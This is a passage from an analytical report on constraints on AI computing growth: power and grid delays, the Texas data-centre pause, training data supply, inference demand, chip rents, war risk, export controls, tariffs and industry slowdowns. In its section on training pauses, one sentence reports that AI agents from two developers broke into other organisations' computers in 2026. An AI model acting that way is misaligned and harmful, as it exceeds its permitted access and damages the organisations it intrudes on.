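Four of the five largest sites reached the expected level. Meta's Prometheus is about a quarter below it and has hardly grown since May, but the shortfall could equally be due to a delay or a revised estimate. The comparison is biased towards success because a site that had fallen far behind would no longer be among the five largest.

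Smaller and less well-funded projects have more trouble. The Information lists several setbacks at American sites, including the cloud company CoreWeave's Texas project with Core Scientific. Delays can also hold up spending even when money is available. Microsoft recently cut its spending forecast and blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

Some chips are certainly waiting for buildings or electricity, but not enough to reduce orders. Nvidia expects record sales, and memory makers have signed customers to contracts for years ahead. TSMC's own checks on American data centres have also been reassuring so far. If powered sites were severely short everywhere, buyers would have good reason to order fewer chips, since a chip loses value while it sits in a warehouse.

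Power shortages could start to delay the installation of AI chips without much warning. Buyers order both chips and power equipment well over a year ahead, and a buyer that is too optimistic about its grid connection finds out only when the chips arrive. The first signs would be longer gaps between the sale of chips and their installation, then postponed deliveries.

### Local opposition and the Texas pause

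Governments can also stop a data centre that already has funding, chips and equipment. Texas is the most important test so far because it has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data, more than any other state.

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit all data centres seeking to join the state's grid and to let none connect until the audit was finished (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The audit covers each project's owners, financing, power and water use, and any steps to limit noise and traffic. Regulators will audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed Batch Zero, the group study for which it had been sorting projects. It also stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to start drawing power.

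Governor Abbott's pause on connecting Texas data centres to the grid may have exempted projects outside ERCOT's area, or with their own power and no grid connection, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 21 September, however, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres. A gas plant normally needs such a permit, so this second pause probably blocked the main way to avoid the first.

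By late November, Texas had ended only the second of its two pauses on projects, the one on environmental permits, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A widely shared story that month had claimed that the state had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after it stopped, but there was no sign by 28 November that ERCOT, the grid operator, had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT has to file its findings by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

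The pause has probably had little effect on world capacity. If Texas accounts for 15% of new computing capacity, in line with its share of tracked sites, and all of it comes four months late, that year's additions would fall by about 7%. This is because, at the current growth rate, about 44% of a year's additions arrive in its last four months. The real effect should be smaller, because the pause did not close sites that were already running. Stargate Abilene reached its expected capacity in November despite the pause.

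The audit might even help serious developers by clearing out speculative requests. A standard contract proposed by Texas regulators would have the same effect, because it would require large customers to pay the full cost of their own connections and part of the cost of wider upgrades, without refunds. A company about to install tens of billions of dollars of chips can afford this more easily than a speculator.

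Opposition to data centres extends well beyond Texas and comes from both the left and the right. Some authorities have imposed moratoria, and lawsuits now claim that these are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!. Permanent bans in a few places would mostly move projects elsewhere, but bans across many states at once would be harder to get around because sites with spare power, land and fast approval are limited.

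Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute, though the evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew tended to have lower retail prices, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales. More recently, wholesale prices in PJM's region rose 76% in a year, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame faulty demand forecasts instead. Voters who see higher bills may support limits on data centres even if data centres had little to do with the increase.

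### Can buyers pay their way out?

Many analysts regard power as the main limit on AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. These executives know their own projects well, but they also want faster permits and have reason to stress the problem in public.

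A December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Its main reason was that energy costs little compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

Electricity costs much less than the computing equipment it powers. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.4 billion at 16 cents each, the average price for American households. The lenders behind Anthropic's TPU deal are paying $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of equipment, or about $7 billion for each year of the lease. If electricity cost twice the household rate, the combined annual cost of equipment and electricity would rise by about 17%. Leaving the equipment idle would waste nearly $600 million a month, so an expensive gas plant that starts supplying power six months earlier can easily pay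 for itself.

AI companies can outbid other customers for turbines and transformers, as they did for wafers, but once they take most of the supply, they will have to wait for manufacturers to expand. At the current growth rate, powering the chips sold in 2027 would take more than half of GE Vernova's reported backlog.

The two sides also have different amounts of power in mind. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably meet the growing demand, and he expects its AI data centres to need as much as 100 GW by the end of the decade. If they needed three-quarters of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, this is growth of only about 35% a year. On the trend in the table above, they would pass 100 GW in early 2028. His argument is convincing for this slower growth, but it does not show that the country could keep up with the current trend.

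On that trend, the United States would need about 64 GW for the chips sold in 2026 and 2027, and another 78 GW for those sold in 2028. If on-site plants supplied 40 GW by 2028 and flexible demand freed the full 76 GW, they would cover about four-fifths of the total, and ordinary grid connections would have to supply the other 26 GW. These sources could power the chips sold through 2027 even if they fell well short of their potential, but to power the 2028 chips as well, nearly all of them would have to deliver in full and on time.

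## Will developers run out of data or of uses for more computing?

A shortage of data would reduce what developers gain from larger training runs, but it would not stop companies from making AI chips. On current trends, the largest runs could use up the public text on the web around 2028. By then, developers will probably also train on a lot of other material, much of it written by models. Demand for chips depends more on how much people use AI than on final training runs, which take only a small share of computing. For most of 2026, customers wanted more chips than they could rent, but by December some developers had rented more than they needed.

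### How much text a training run needs

A rule of thumb links a model's training compute to its size and its data:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model reads. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only those. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token.

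A developer can spend the same C on a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, used a ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, which Hoffmann and colleagues had found to make the best use of a training budget. With N = D ÷ 20, the formula becomes

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

Because of the square root, a hundred times as much computing calls for only ten times as much data.

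| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 40 trillion | about 800 trillion |

The first row shows what the rule recommends for a run of Grok 4's size, not what xAI used. If the largest run grows 5× a year from mid-2025, it will reach the size in the second row in mid-2028 and the size in the third in spring 2029.

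Developers often use more data than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per weight, and the 8-billion-weight version on almost a hundred times. For a fixed amount of computing, using five times as many tokens per weight multiplies the data needed by √5, or about 2.2.

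### When public text could run out

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of text from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

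Much of this text is low quality. Earlier experiments suggested that developers could use only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without making their models worse. But developers can train a model on the same text several times, though each repetition helps less. The paper counts repetition as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two corrections nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

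The paper projected that training sets would reach this size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers used five times the recommended ratio of tokens to weights, the limit would come about a year earlier, at roughly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That projection used data up to 2024, and outsiders have had little chance to check it since. Under the 20-to-1 rule, Grok 4's training run would need only a tenth of the usable text. If training compute then grew 5× a year, runs would reach the limit in mid-2028, in line with the paper's median. At the higher ratio, they would reach it in early 2027. The lull in new record-sized sites described above could slow that growth and delay both dates.

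### Other sources of training data

Repeating text can't extend the supply much further, because the 400 trillion tokens already include repetition. Images and video would help for a while. The paper estimates that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the indexed web would give about four times as much data, enough under the square-root rule to support about 18 times as much computing. Growth of 5× a year would use this up in less than two years, even if a token of video were as useful for training a language model as a token of text.

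Private text is another large source. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens, and the paper estimates that using this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy, and several rival companies hold the text. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

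AI models already produce far more text than the indexed web contains. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that AI services process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Most of those are input, but if one in nine is output, as in the article's standard request, models write about 4,400 trillion tokens a quarter, nearly nine times as many as the indexed web holds.

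The quality of model-written text is a bigger problem than the quantity. When developers repeatedly train models on other models' output, the new models' output can become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the damage. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples.

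In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released in late 2024 and early 2025, learned this way to work through mathematics and programming problems. It is less clear how much the method can improve a model at work that a program can't check, such as judging a legal argument. The leading companies publish too little about their training data to settle this.

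Both methods use a lot of computing. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N. If a developer keeps only one attempt in ten, each token it keeps takes about 20N FLOP to produce, more than three times what training on it takes. Memory speed also limits writing more than training, so chips run further below their peak speed when writing. A shortage of human text could therefore increase demand for chips, if the synthetic data is good enough to be worth making.

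Models also learn more from the same text as training methods improve. Partly for this reason, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about 60% a year, according to an estimate cited by Villalobos and colleagues. They expected such gains, along with synthetic data, to overcome the data shortage. That still seems likely, but the evidence is much stronger for mathematics and programming than for other subjects.

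### How large can a single run get?

Even if developers have enough data, training runs that have reached the nine-month limit discussed earlier can grow only by using more computing power at once. A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 14 million H100e running at 30% of their peak speed. That is almost four times the capacity expected at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028.

Adding chips to a training run becomes less effective because the chips have to exchange results and wait for each other, and more chips cannot remove these waits. The chips process one batch of text, combine their results and adjust the model's weights before starting the next batch. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, so chips working on one layer have to wait for results from the layer before.

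The 14 million H100e would have to process about 34 million tokens a second to get through 800 trillion in nine months. If each batch took one second, it would contain only two or three tokens per H100e. The model's 40 trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 500 H100s, so at least hundreds of chips would have to work together on every token. They could easily spend more time exchanging results than calculating. Larger batches would give each chip more to do between exchanges, but past a certain size the extra text barely improves each adjustment to the weights.

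Keeping millions of chips busy with little work each is probably a harder problem at this scale than the delay itself. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to real tests and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds for each step in writing text. If the minimum time for a training step on a huge cluster were 20 times as long, or a tenth of a second, nine months would still allow about 240 million steps, and batches of 3.4 million tokens would be enough.

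Spreading a training run over distant sites would require very fast links or methods that exchange data less often, because the sites would have to exchange adjustments for 40 trillion weights. At one byte each, that is 40 terabytes per batch. The distance itself adds little delay, since light in optical fibre covers 3,000 kilometres in about 15 milliseconds.

### Is demand for AI outgrowing supply?

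These limits on training would affect chip sales less than one might expect, because final training runs probably use only about 5% of OpenAI's computing. If the largest runs stopped growing, developers could still use new chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference.

In an Epoch AI article, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla tried to compare the supply of inference with the demand for it. They asked how many tokens per second the world could generate if every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips provided about 40% of the world's arithmetic capacity.

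To answer a user, a chip first processes the whole input at once, limited mostly by how fast it can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, limited mostly by memory speed. A server can process one user's input while writing another's answer, so the total time is roughly the time needed for all the arithmetic or for all the memory traffic, whichever is longer.

The authors then compared this model with 111 tests of the closely related Kimi K2.5, collected by SemiAnalysis. The unadjusted model predicted speeds about five times too high on average, though the error was smaller for large, busy systems. After correction, one 72-chip GB200 rack writes about 400,000 tokens a second when inputs are short. The totals depend heavily on the length of the input:

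| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output from all GB200s and GB300s (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimates that this supply grows 3.4× a year for a model of fixed size. That figure may be too high, because growth in arithmetic capacity has since slowed to about 2.6× a year. Capacity for agents, however, has grown faster.

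Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes grew about 10× in a year, as did Exponential View's total for all providers. Use of some smaller platforms grew faster or more slowly than that. According to I/O Fund, an investment research site, weekly use of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, rose from 5 to 25 trillion tokens in the six months to May 2026, an annual rate of about 25×. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, went from 10 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 to 40 trillion in mid-July, an annual rate of a little over 6×.

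Total use, though, was still well below the estimated capacity. Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter equals about 5 billion a second, of which about 560 million would be output if the one-in-nine ratio holds. That output is less than 3% of the 20 billion a second in the first row of the table. If demand grows 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would catch up with supply in spring 2029.

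Chips became scarce long before that, for several likely reasons. Many popular models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, although part of the difference is profit. Agents work with longer inputs, and developers need many of the same chips for research. Requests also bunch together at busy times, and Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

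Long agent sessions could use up the supply much sooner. Emberson and Sevilla imagined all of the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI daily using it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do. Those programmers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, while the supply for the longest inputs is 500 million a second.

The difference between 10× and 3.4× almost certainly overstates the growing shortage. The supply figure is for a fixed model, while the demand figures include tokens from all models, even small, cheap ones. If the average computing needed per token fell by two-thirds each year, supply would also grow about 10× and the gap would disappear. Epoch AI describes articles in this series as informal analyses that represent their authors' views.

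### What chip rents show

Rental prices show more directly whether demand for chips exceeds supply. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents for Hopper chips like the H100 to fall as Blackwell arrived. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some companies were subletting parts of the clusters they had rented.

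SemiAnalysis bases its data on chip rental prices on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and it also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent. In May, Epoch AI estimated that rents had risen about 30% for the year and considered demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. But part of the increase came from tighter supply, because memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new systems.

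Rents kept rising until autumn. By late October, they were up 35% since January for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. The H200's larger increase fits with growing demand for long inputs, which benefit from its extra memory. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published the figures, using data from Ornn, which arranges short-term rentals. The firm's crypto fund led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* Both companies therefore benefit from a strong market, though the data may still be accurate.

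By December the evidence was less clear. Index providers still reported fairly stable rents, but prices for multi-year contracts had fallen considerably, according to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had taken on too many servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One of the companies reselling capacity earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, so not every reseller is a failing start-up.

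SpaceX reportedly cut its hourly price for smaller groups of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12. Sen also reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering those chips for about $5 an hour, nearly a quarter below the going rate.

These cuts look smaller next to the earlier increases. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the new price is still $4 to $4.80 per H100e-hour, about three times what long contracts cost in August 2025. The 50,000 H200s equal only about 4% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and Anthropic may simply want newer chips. It has committed up to $120.5 billion to rent computing from SpaceX through 2029.

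### Could demand for chips fall?

The price of tokens has fallen while chip rents have risen, as Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For a company that rents chips and sells tokens,

revenue per chip = price per token × tokens per chip

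If the price per token halves, each chip has to generate twice as many tokens to cover the same rent. Better software can provide some of that increase. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a server's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. If rents also rise, the software has to improve even faster.

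Customers can also get the same work done for less. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending most, because cheap models can do much of the work.

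Lower prices do not necessarily reduce demand for chips. If tokens become 80% cheaper and customers use ten times as many, spending doubles. The number of chips needed rises if token use grows faster than the number of tokens each chip can produce. Cheaper AI has often led to much more use, and Ornn argues that open models will keep older chips profitable for longer.

But recent figures suggest that this effect has weakened. 世界新聞網 cites a TechCrunch report that total AI spending, as measured by OpenRouter and Ramp, had stalled, partly because use had not grown enough to offset lower prices. OpenRouter and Ramp see only part of the market, and much of the rental data comes from specialised cloud companies, while the hyperscalers account for most of the demand. A few months of flat spending in this part of the market is also weak evidence compared with the hyperscalers' record orders and long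 backlogs. The evidence would be much stronger if the hyperscalers' cloud sales slowed too.

The fall in multi-year contract prices deserves more attention than the occasional resale of idle chips. Stable short-term rents and cheaper long contracts suggest that chips are still scarce, but that customers expect them to be easier to get later or expect Rubin to make today's chips less valuable. SemiAnalysis notes that specialised cloud companies use long contracts to secure loans to buy chips. If those contracts bring in less, the companies can borrow less for new capacity, even if their existing chips are fully rented.

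## Could war, trade controls or deliberate restraint interrupt growth?

A war or blockade that closed Taiwan's chip plants could stop nearly all growth in AI computing capacity within months. Trade controls and deliberate restraint have had much smaller effects. Export controls mostly change which countries get the chips, American tariffs exempt most AI hardware, and the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 have not visibly reduced chip orders.

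### A halt compared with a slowdown

Shortages of money, memory or power tend to slow growth gradually, while a war or an earthquake can stop sales outright. If sales follow the current trend through December, the stock will be about 49 million H100e at the end of 2026. The table continues from that figure, on the assumption that the plants survive each halt undamaged and that sales then resume at their old level and growth rate.

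| From January 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2028 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5× a year | 122 | 306 |
| Sales stop for three months | 98 | 243 |
| Sales growth drops to 1.5× a year | 93 | 159 |
| Sales stop for a whole year | 49 | 122 |

Three months without sales would reduce capacity at the end of 2027 by almost as much as a lasting drop in growth to 1.5× a year. By the end of 2028, the slower growth would have reduced it by far more. By the end of 2029, even the year-long halt would leave more capacity than the slower growth, at 306 million H100e compared with 258 million. But a war could also destroy the plants, and growth would then stay slow for the years it took to rebuild them.

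### What a halt in Taiwan or South Korea would stop

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 62%. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, cites a 2023 working paper that puts its share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92%. The two sources probably define "advanced" differently, and the higher figure is the better guide for AI chips.

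A blockade of Taiwan would keep finished chips on the island and cut off the fuel, chemicals and spare parts that the plants need. Sales of AI chips would fall to almost nothing within weeks. After an earthquake, the ports would probably stay open, and chips that TSMC had already packaged could keep shipping for about two months. Ruined wafers would reduce sales three or four months later, because TSMC makes the dies that far ahead of sale. TSMC had most of its machines running again within days of the large earthquake of April 2024, so only a quake that wrecked the buildings would be comparable to a blockade.

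A halt to memory production in South Korea would also stop shipments of AI chips, which cannot ship without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix and Samsung make most of it, and Micron could not expand fast enough to replace them.

Plants in the United States and Japan could replace little of Taiwan's output today. Nearly all new AI chips need 3-nanometre dies, which TSMC will not mass-produce in either country before the second half of 2027. Its first Arizona fab is one or two generations behind Taiwan's best, according to the unsigned analysis *Taiwan & TSMC*. That fab could probably make dies for Blackwell chips, but most of the packaging would still have to be done in Taiwan. Intel's packaging lines should handle only about a tenth as many wafers as TSMC's in 2027. Dependence on Taiwan should ease later, since TSMC is investing $265 billion in American factories, according to Reuters'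 *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026).

Chips already in data centres would keep running through a halt, because they need electricity and some repairs but no regular deliveries from Taiwan. Chips sold before 2025 will make up only 14% of the stock at the end of 2026, so capacity would fall little even if owners scrapped all of them. The largest developers could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for rented chips, though at much higher prices. ITIF cites an estimate that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. Prices for AI chips would probably rise more, because they depend on Taiwan more than most chips do.

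The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that in a shooting war one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. China would gain little by capturing what remained, since much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know. The essay also expects China's own chip production to suffer less than Taiwan's. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Both could be right, because Carey traced all kinds of chips through each country's whole economy, while the essay is about China's factories. China would then have a larger share of a very small supply of new AI chips.

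The 2026 war in Iran was a much milder test. In April, Josh You of Epoch AI thought even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the expansion of computing, though it could slow data centre projects and disrupt Gulf investment. Chip sales kept growing over the following months.

### Export controls and the world total

Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records. American export controls help keep China's share low, but they have much less effect on the world total. As long as demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, the company can sell the chips China doesn't get to other customers.

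The American rules on the H200 rest on the same assumption. Until January 2026 the United States presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review. Under its conditions, a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to users in the United States, and making the chips for export could not take foundry capacity from American buyers.

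The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, largely because Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and has since stopped shipping them. Around 600,000 H200s, equal to about a week of global AI chip sales at the current rate, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

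A rule announced on 16 November 2026 goes after rented computing. Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips anywhere in the world, but they could generally rent them from foreign data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is

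12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

750 H100s running for nine months at 30% of peak speed could perform about a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report how they use the chips.

The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027. That is roughly a tenth of a year's sales at the rate Nvidia forecasts for its next quarter. Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect revenue because so many other customers are waiting. She has reason to reassure investors, but her claim is consistent with the shortages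 of memory and packaging. If supply caught up with demand, the controls would start to reduce the world total of AI computing capacity.

An earlier version of the trade controls reduced global AI computing capacity. Nvidia used full-size dies for the slowed H20s it sold to China in 2024. If it had made H100s from those dies instead, it would have sold about 25% more computing capacity in the third quarter of that year. The loss was smaller for inference, because Nvidia slowed the H20's arithmetic but not its memory.

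### What China can make itself

Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. In a November report for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier put the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents and has 170 MW of IT power. That is 18% of the power Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, so Horinger gets only about 40% as much computing from each watt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

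Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates put Huawei's computing output at around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach only about 11%.

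While high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, keeping it out of China probably raises the world's total computing capacity a little, because Nvidia's chips get more computing power from each gigabyte than Chinese chips do. Controls on chipmaking machines could reduce the total, because without them Chinese factories might eventually add a large new source of supply.

Smuggling changes China's share of computing power more than the world total. Isabel Juniewicz estimated for Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Her median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's. Trade records support her account but don't prove it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

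Chinese retaliation could harm global computing capacity more than the controls themselves, because it could restrict materials that chipmakers need. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's commerce ministry had also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November to keep the trade truce that runs out in January, which gives both governments a reason to hold back.

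### Tariffs

The United States has charged a 25% tariff on some advanced logic chips since January 2026, but chips for American data centres are exempt. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, importers paid almost none of the tariff on $143.2 billion of computer imports in the first half of the year. The full duty would have been about $36 billion. The government was due to finish a review that could end the exemption by 1 July, but had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

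By 26 November the government had still not announced broader chip tariffs. The new tariffs it proposed that week, on imports from 14 economies, leave out chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Taiwan's economy minister told parliament that chip companies that build plants in the United States will also get exemptions based on 2.5 times the capacity they build there, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*.

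If American data centres had to pay the 25% tariff and their owners did not raise their budgets, each dollar would buy 20% less hardware. Because 72% of new capacity goes to the United States, the world would add about 14% less that year. At the current pace, that would delay growth by about two months, after which it could continue as before. Nvidia could reduce the effect by absorbing part of the tariff from its profit margin.

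### Why pausing training does not stop the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and some employees of the leading companies also called for a slowdown.

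Pausing a training run leaves its chips in place and free for other work, such as answering customers' requests. Most leading developers don't own their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI mostly rents under contracts that last several years, so during a pause of a few weeks it would still have the chips and owe rent on them. The cloud companies that own the chips usually order new ones more than a year ahead.

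Spending during the pauses fits this. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter exceeded its bill for the whole first half of the year. New models also kept appearing, and by mid-November Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. But the pauses were too short to show what a long one would do. If developers stopped improving their models for a year or more, investors might expect less revenue and companies might order fewer chips for later years.

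### What would limit the hardware itself

A legal limit on the size of training runs would leave the chips free for inference and experiments. A law or treaty would have to restrict chip sales, data centres or chip factories to limit total computing capacity. The November export rule already counts the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies. Governments could similarly count and limit what each data centre provides to all customers, but companies could build more sites unless the total across sites was also limited. Companies could also get around local bans on data centres by building elsewhere.

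Freezing chip sales at their 2026 level would be stricter, but the world would still add about 29 million H100e each year, and the stock would more than double by the end of 2028.

Stopping deliveries of EUV machines would be easier to enforce, because only ASML makes them, but it would take longer to work. On Patel's assumptions, the machines in place at the start of 2027 could make all the chips AI needs to stay on its current trend until 2028 or 2029, if AI companies outbid other buyers for the machines' output.

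Any limit on chips would require reliable data on how many there are and where. Such data is hard to get, as Juniewicz's smuggling estimate shows. Its upper bound is more than five times its lower bound. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use would help.

The political obstacles are larger. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at their November meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But safety rules need not reduce the number of chips. A freeze at current levels would leave the United States with about seven times China's computing capacity, so Beijing would have little reason to accept one.

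## What do forecasters project, and how good were earlier projections?

Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 mostly underestimated how fast the world would add AI hardware. Their figures for training compute are much harder to check, because leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs. Projections of the world's stock of AI hardware at the end of 2028 range from about 120 million H100e, if annual sales stop growing after 2026, to 345 million, if sales keep growing at the present pace.

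### How forecasters work

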